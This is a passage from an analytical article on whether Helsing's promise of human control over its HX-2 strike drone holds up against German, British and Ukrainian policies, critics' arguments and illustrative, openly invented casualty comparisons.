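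The crew that DW visited near Pokrovsk used the HX-2 in this way. Ukrinform's account seems to attribute the decision not to let Ukrainian drones attack without confirmation to Helsing, while Fiorenza's report for Janes describes it as Ukraine's choice. This matters because a Ukrainian rule would also apply to drones from other manufacturers, and Ukraine could not get around a restriction by Helsing simply by changing its own orders.

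Germany paid for the 4,000 HF-1s but claims no control over how Ukraine uses them. In January 2025 the German government (Bundesregierung) stated in *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* that the contract is between the company and Ukraine, that Ukraine is responsible for using the drones lawfully once it has received them, and that no German authority had helped to program the software.

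Members of parliament asked whether anybody could abort an attack once it had begun, and whether a person or the software would do so. The German government refused to answer, saying that details would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities. That is a fair reason to keep the drone's weaknesses secret during a war, but a less convincing one for not saying whether Germany made human approval a condition of its funding. The government did say it does not consider the drones fully autonomous weapons, because they are not completely outside human control.

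### Britain

Britain, which has tested the HX-2, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to the defence ministry's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it by setting its operational parameters in advance.

Britain therefore accepted in 2022 much the same distinction that Germany adopted in 2026. An HX-2 that loses its link before confirmation could satisfy the British policy if a commander had set a small search area, a short time limit and a narrow type of target. The ministry also gives an example similar to Germany's, a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

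This flexibility is reasonable for a ship at sea but gives an HX-2 crew little guidance. The policy does not specify how large a search area can be, or how many civilians can live in it, before setting parameters is no longer enough human control. Britain was among the countries with reservations about committing to a binding treaty in November, according to ZDFheute, so it is unlikely to accept a stricter international rule soon.

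### Is Helsing's promise stricter than the buyers' rules?

The answer depends on whether one uses the product page's phrase "in or on the loop" for the comparison or Brünjes' statement that, under present conditions, a person must approve each attack. The table assumes that an attack counts as a critical decision.

| Official position or practice | Compared with "in or on the loop" | Compared with approval of each attack |
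|---|---|---|
| German AI concept: interaction "whenever possible", limits set in advance | Helsing is stricter | Helsing is stricter |
| Bundeswehr statement on loitering munitions: the operator decides before the attack | Helsing is looser | About equal |
| Ukraine: no detailed public rule, but crews reportedly confirm targets | Helsing is looser than this practice | About equal to this practice |
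| British policy: parameters set in advance can be enough | Helsing is stricter | Helsing is stricter |

Even "on the loop" control requires a person who watches the attack and can stop it. The German concept and the British policy do not always require such a person, so as written, both allow more autonomy than the manufacturer's promise does.

Helsing's stricter wording protects civilians only if the company keeps to it when a customer wants less human control. If the German brigade in Lithuania asked for an update that let the HX-2 attack without confirmation in an evacuated forest, the defence ministry could plausibly argue that the update was consistent with the ministry's AI concept. Helsing would then have to choose between its promise of a human in or on the loop and its principle that democracies decide the ethical questions. It has not said publicly which would take priority.

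## How do critics read Helsing's ethics claims, and how does the company answer?

Critics doubt that Helsing could keep its promise of human control if a customer wanted something else, but only some of them mention the company. Tobias Pflüger, a former member of parliament for the Left, writes about the HX-2 in *Vor der Beschaffungsentscheidung* (2026), an article for IMI, a peace-research group in Tübingen. The political scientist Frank Sauer names the drone in an interview. Jutta Weber, a professor at Paderborn University who studies AI-based warfare, and Thomas Küchenmeister of Stop Killer Robots speak about AI weapons in general. Helsing's answers come from its ethics text and its founders' interviews, not from a direct exchange with these critics.

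### Would the wording fit almost any weapon?

Eckert criticizes the Bundeswehr's AI concept because it doesn't specify when in an attack a person must be involved. He does not make the same criticism of Helsing, but the company's promise of a human "in or on the loop for all critical decisions" leaves much the same question open.

In the Industriemagazin interview *Defence KI Ukraine*, Sauer describes loitering munitions as one-way drones that select and attack targets by themselves, and gives the HX-2 as an example of what Germany is buying. Helsing, by contrast, describes a procedure in which an operator confirms the target. Sauer may have been talking about what such drones can do rather than how crews use them, but Helsing's wording does little to correct his description.

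Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, writes that the concept of meaningful human control still needs a clearer definition, and Helsing could reply to its critics that nobody has a precise one. But Helsing only has to describe its own drone, while diplomats have to find words that cover ships, mines and aircraft. The company could write that the HX-2 begins an attack only on objects a person has confirmed, if that is true.

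Sauer offers a better defence of flexible wording. He considers the demand for a human in the loop too crude, because a frigate's crew facing nine fast anti-ship missiles has no time for manual approval. In his view, people have control if they know the situation and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and, where necessary, influence it. They must then answer for using it.

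This is a good argument for the frigate, but an HX-2 approaching a tank usually has time to wait for approval and lacks only a link to its operator. Sauer's test also requires the crew to know what the drone will do when that link fails. The critics are right that Helsing's phrase can be interpreted broadly, but changing "in or on" to "in" would not by itself ensure that the operator understands the weapon.

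Other manufacturers make firmer commitments. Wallstreet-online's *Rheinmetall-Chef zieht die rote Linie* reports that Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, said a human takes the final decision in every system his company makes. However, "final decision" could still mean the decision to launch.

### Can an update or a customer remove the restraint?

*Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, argues that calling a technology autonomous hides the decisions of the people who design it, choose its data and update it. The article is not about Helsing, but its point applies to the HX-2, because people decided that the drone should wait for confirmation and could change that decision. The worry is more than theoretical, since Simon Brünjes has said that an attack without contact was "technically" possible, but there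 is no public evidence that anyone has removed the requirement.

Helsing presents the customer's freedom to decide as an advantage. onvista's *Rüstungs-Startup Helsing stellt europäische Gefechtsfeld-KI vor* (2026) reports that when Gundbert Scherf introduced Clarity, the company's targeting software, he said that European forces would have full control over it and that nobody could disable it from outside. This addresses the fear that Washington might switch off software that European armies depend on.

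But if nobody can disable the software from outside, Helsing can't either. If an army let Clarity pass targets to weapons without human approval, Helsing could protest, refuse further updates or perhaps sue, but it could not stop the software. Scherf was not talking about the HX-2, and it is unclear whether Helsing sells the drone on similar terms. If it does, Helsing's promise of human control depends on the customer continuing to agree.

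Benedikt Bussmann, the military ethicist who joined Rheinmetall, told trend that no system is completely safe from misuse, and that the people who use one against its purpose and ignore the rules are the problem, not the system. That defence is fair if a thief steals a drone and attacks a school, but it is weaker for the HX-2 because Helsing itself advertises attacks without a signal. An army that enabled such attacks would be using an advertised function, and a critic could reasonably ask why Helsing had included it.

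A technical lock on the confirmation setting could reduce the risk without giving Helsing a veto. The defence ministry could hold the digital key, require two offices to sign any change, and have the drone record which version it flew with. This would prevent a frustrated crew from dropping the confirmation overnight, though a government could still do so. No such lock on the HX-2 is publicly known.

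### Can outsiders check what Helsing says?

Even a person who takes part in an attack may not be able to check the software. taz's *Internationale Abkommen über KI-Waffen*, which discusses AI weapons in general, points out that by the time a human becomes involved, the software has already made partial decisions that the human can hardly retrace. An HX-2 operator might see a box around a tank and approve the attack without noticing two people under a nearby tree whom the software did not mark. People outside the army have even less information than the operator does.

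Helsing agrees in principle that others should be able to check what it does. In its ethics text, it calls for auditable technology and for internal ethics processes that are "transparent and standardised" and provide accountability "both at the time and historically". An internal process can help managers explain a decision later, but it does not let anyone else examine it.

There is better evidence that Helsing is open with its customers. In November 2026 it gave the German procurement office the source code of the Mission Operating System Bundeswehr, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). This is the core software of a combat aircraft project, not of the HX-2, but the handover shows that Helsing is willing to let a government inspect at least some of its software. A government with the source code may also be able to change it, which can make it easier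 to remove a restraint.

To check target recognition, an inspector would need the trained model and a large set of test scenes as well as the source code. Whether the software labels an object a tank depends on millions of numerical values it has learned from images.

Helsing and its customers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. If Russian units knew that an HX-2 never attacks without confirmation, they would know that jamming it early could save their tanks. But Brünjes had already told journalists much of this about the drones in Ukraine. An inspector with security clearance could find out whether any available setting allows an attack without confirmation, and report to a parliamentary committee. Until an inspection like this happens, the public has to rely on Helsing's word, which may be true.

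### Does talk of ethics mainly help to sell the weapon?

An interviewer asked Bussmann whether he was a fig leaf for Rheinmetall. Bussmann answered that ethical fig leaves exist, but that ethics was not Rheinmetall's job. He said he would object if Rheinmetall suddenly claimed to be building "ethical weapons systems". He argued that war cannot become ethical from within, so any civilising influence has to come from politics and diplomacy.

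He did not mention Helsing, and he is not a neutral judge of it. He works in business development for the air force and space sector at Rheinmetall, which competes with Helsing for defence money but has also worked with it. PresseBox published the announcement of a partnership between the two companies when Helsing made only software.

Helsing says that its founders wanted "to put ethics at the core of defence technology development", which describes a way of working and is not literally a claim that its weapons are ethical. Bussmann supports a similar approach under the name "ethics by design". The disagreement is about what customers and voters may conclude from it. Bussmann calls the idea of a clean war an illusion, because it makes no difference to the victim whether a drone or a shell hits them. He also warns that people kill more readily when killing feels abstract. Jutta Weber considers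 ethical warfare with autonomous weapons hardly possible, according to MOZ's *Rüstung* (2026).

Marius Pletsch of the German Peace Society warns that manufacturers' references to mine clearance and rescuing the wounded could be a "tranquilliser" for the public debate. He was responding to a discussion of armed and unarmed ground robots. His warning applies only partly to Helsing, because the company does not claim that the HX-2 has any purpose other than destroying targets.

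The evidence that ethics helps Helsing recruit comes from the company itself. It is proud that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview, and it holds regular workshops on the subject. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur, Scherf told *Der Spiegel* that many employees come from outside the arms industry and want to be able to stand behind the products morally. An engineer who could work for a car manufacturer may need such reassurance before agreeing to work on warhead guidance.

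The company's ethics could still be sincere. Employees who joined because of its promises might refuse to remove the confirmation step, or resign over it. But the public might never hear why, because workers at the HX-2 factory sign confidentiality agreements, according to 24 Kanal, and engineers probably do too.

Pflüger complains that ethics received too little attention. When Germany debated armed drones in 2020 and 2021, he writes, ethical criteria for their use played a central role, partly to legitimise the purchase. He found hardly any political debate about such criteria before the Bundestag committees voted on the HX-2 in February 2026. People were arguing instead about whether the drone worked. The defence ministry's AI concept later filled part of this gap.

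Helsing could follow its rule of human approval even if the rule also helps it sell drones, so the company's motives do not establish whether its promise is true. If Helsing turned down a profitable order because the buyer wanted to remove human approval, that would be much stronger evidence of commitment than a workshop.

### Is it enough to sell only to democracies?

Helsing says it pays particular attention to choosing which democracies to work with. It uses numerical and other guidelines to assess countries, and says many decisions are straightforward while some need more information. It does not give the criteria in its ethics text.

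Küchenmeister, who coordinates the German branch of Stop Killer Robots, gives a reason to doubt that such a test shows much about human control. He told taz that the countries blocking rules in Geneva are the leading developers and users of autonomous systems. The newspaper names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main ones, and all but Russia choose their governments in competitive elections.

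The same article describes Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on anonymous intelligence sources, an officer needed barely 20 seconds to approve a person as a target. The system had classified 37,000 people as suspected militants with an error rate of about 10 percent, which would mean some 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denies the report. If it is accurate, an elected government used a system with a human in the loop who had almost no time to think. Lavender is unrelated to Helsing, but the case is a reason not to judge a decision by the kind of state that makes it.

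The customer test still has value because a dictatorship might use strike drones against protesters, and no court or newspaper could expose it. German members of parliament can question the government, and a newspaper obtained the Bundestag research service's critical opinion. But these checks take weeks or years and an HX-2's final approach takes seconds, so they can change the rules for later attacks but cannot stop one under way. A stored drone could also outlast the government that passed Helsing's test.

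The test helps decide who should have the weapon. But if a blameless democracy allowed attacks without human confirmation, an HX-2 could still hit a bus that no person had looked at.

### Must democracies build these weapons to control them?

Helsing's broader answer is that societies that care about ethics cannot leave advanced defence technology to others. The company expects other states to build AI weapons anyway. A country that buys them abroad gets someone else's design choices, the company argues, so it has to develop the technology at home if it wants to make those choices itself.

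Scherf has also said that democracies need to "out-innovate and out-pace autocratic regimes". In Ethik und Militär's *If You Do Without Superior Technologies You Forgo the Ability to Act*, a supporter of the planned European fighter system FCAS similarly argues that potential enemies already use AI, decide faster and have a better view of the situation. On this account, an army that gives up such technology also gives up its ability to act responsibly, because it can no longer decide how the fighting goes.

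The point about design choices is convincing. If Germany bought a foreign drone that attacked whenever it lost contact, Germany might be unable to change that behavior. Ukraine's trouble with the speed limit on Starlink terminals shows how much a foreign supplier can decide for its customer.

But a country that controls the design can use it to require human confirmation or to remove that requirement. So although the argument gives democracies a reason to build such drones, it doesn't show that a particular drone is under human control. The wish to "out-pace" the enemy may even weaken that control. Weber told taz that the Geneva Conventions require a human to make the final decision to kill, and that this cannot work when decisions happen at machine speed. Her claim goes further than the text of the conventions, which lawyers interpret in different ways, but her practical worry is sound.

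At the launch of Clarity, Helsing's chief technology officer, Robert Fink, said that no military can evaluate today's flood of data by hand, Trams reports. His remark unintentionally supports the critics' argument, because a person who authorises one of the software's proposals cannot repeat the whole analysis and has to trust much of it.

A company can also build the technology and still support common limits on it. Papperger wants global rules like those for nuclear weapons and says no company or individual can set them. Bussmann also calls for international regulation. Helsing says it is well placed to contribute to "international guidelines", a more modest goal than binding rules.

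### Whom does a drone protect if jamming stops it?

The military case for Helsing's design is also an ethical one. Sauer describes a conflict of aims for loitering munitions in heavily jammed areas, where the operator eventually loses remote control. A rule that stops the drone at that point may keep it from hitting a bus, but it also prevents a strike on an enemy tank.

Suppose 100 HX-2s fly towards 100 tanks that are about to attack a town, and jamming cuts 60 of the links before the operators can confirm. If those 60 drones have to break off, 60 tanks continue their attack, and the defenders and residents suffer. If the drones may attack, and their software picks the wrong object 2 percent of the time, they would make about one wrong attack and could hit up to 59 tanks. Someone who insists on confirmation has to accept responsibility for what the tanks do when the drones break off.

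The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the software were wrong 20 percent of the time, because the area was full of wrecks and tractors, there would be 12 wrong attacks. The defenders might also have a relay aircraft, a second group of drones or artillery. Much of the benefit is available without giving up confirmation, since in Case A the operator approves the target and the drone completes the attack despite jamming. The argument strongly supports that function, but it supports Case B only if the error rate is low, which nobody has demonstrated.

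### Is the drone more precise than "blind" artillery?

Scherf told *Der Spiegel* that conventional artillery lands largely "blind" compared with AI-supported weapons. For unguided shells there is a lot of truth in this. Gunners measure how widely shells scatter by the *circular error probable*, or CEP, the radius around the aiming point within which half of them land. If the errors are random and equal in all directions, the chance that a shell lands within a distance *r* is

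*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²).

With a CEP of 100 metres, which is plausible at long range, only 0.7 percent of shells land within 10 metres of the tank. Gunners would need to fire 100 shells for an even chance of landing at least one that close, and nearly all of them would explode farther away. A working HX-2 dives at the tank. Its warhead weighs up to 4 kilograms, while a standard 155-millimetre shell weighs more than 40.

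Even Bussmann hopes AI's precision could reduce destruction. He adds that a machine with strict rules would not commit a massacre out of hatred, as soldiers have.

Calling artillery "blind" is an exaggeration. Observation drones help gunners correct their aim, and satellite-guided shells can land within a few metres of their target if nobody jams them. Precision also only means hitting what the weapon aims at, so a drone that dives exactly onto the wrong truck is still precise.

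The reported results are inconclusive. Helsing says that about 70 percent of HX-2 combat missions in Ukraine succeed, according to 24 Kanal's summary of a *New York Times* report. IMI quotes *Die Welt* on one Ukrainian unit whose Helsing drones achieved "hits or near-hits" in about 40 percent of missions. That category does not help in comparing precision, because a drone that narrowly misses a tank may hit the house next to it.

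Another example with invented numbers shows what is missing. Suppose artillery needs 30 shells to destroy a tank, and one shell in 300 harms a civilian. Suppose 2 percent of the drones an army launches hit the wrong object and harm three civilians each time.

| Invented case | Shells or drones used | Civilians harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery destroys 100 tanks | 3,000 | 10 |
| Drones destroy 100 tanks, 70% succeed | 143 | about 9 |
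| Drones destroy 100 tanks, 36% succeed | 278 | about 17 |
| Drones destroy 300 tanks, 70% succeed | 429 | about 26 |

The drone is slightly better than artillery in one case and clearly worse in another, and the two cases differ only in the drone's success rate. In the last row, it harms fewer civilians per tank than artillery but more in total, because the army attacks more often. An army might do so because the drone costs about 17,500 euros, according to 24 Kanal, and its crew is in little danger.

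To support Scherf's claim, Helsing or an army would need to record:

- every launch, including the drones that crashed and where they came down
- what the operator confirmed, what the drone struck and when the link failed
- how many civilians each attack killed or injured, according to independent investigators
- the same information for guided and unguided artillery against similar targets in similar places
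- how many attacks the army carried out before and after it received the drones

No such comparison for the HX-2 is publicly known, and even a favourable one would cover only harm, not who made the decision. Scherf also said that better reconnaissance by AI could produce more precise hits than human operators achieve under pressure. If so, that is a reason to rely less on the operator, whose approval is the main safeguard Helsing offers.
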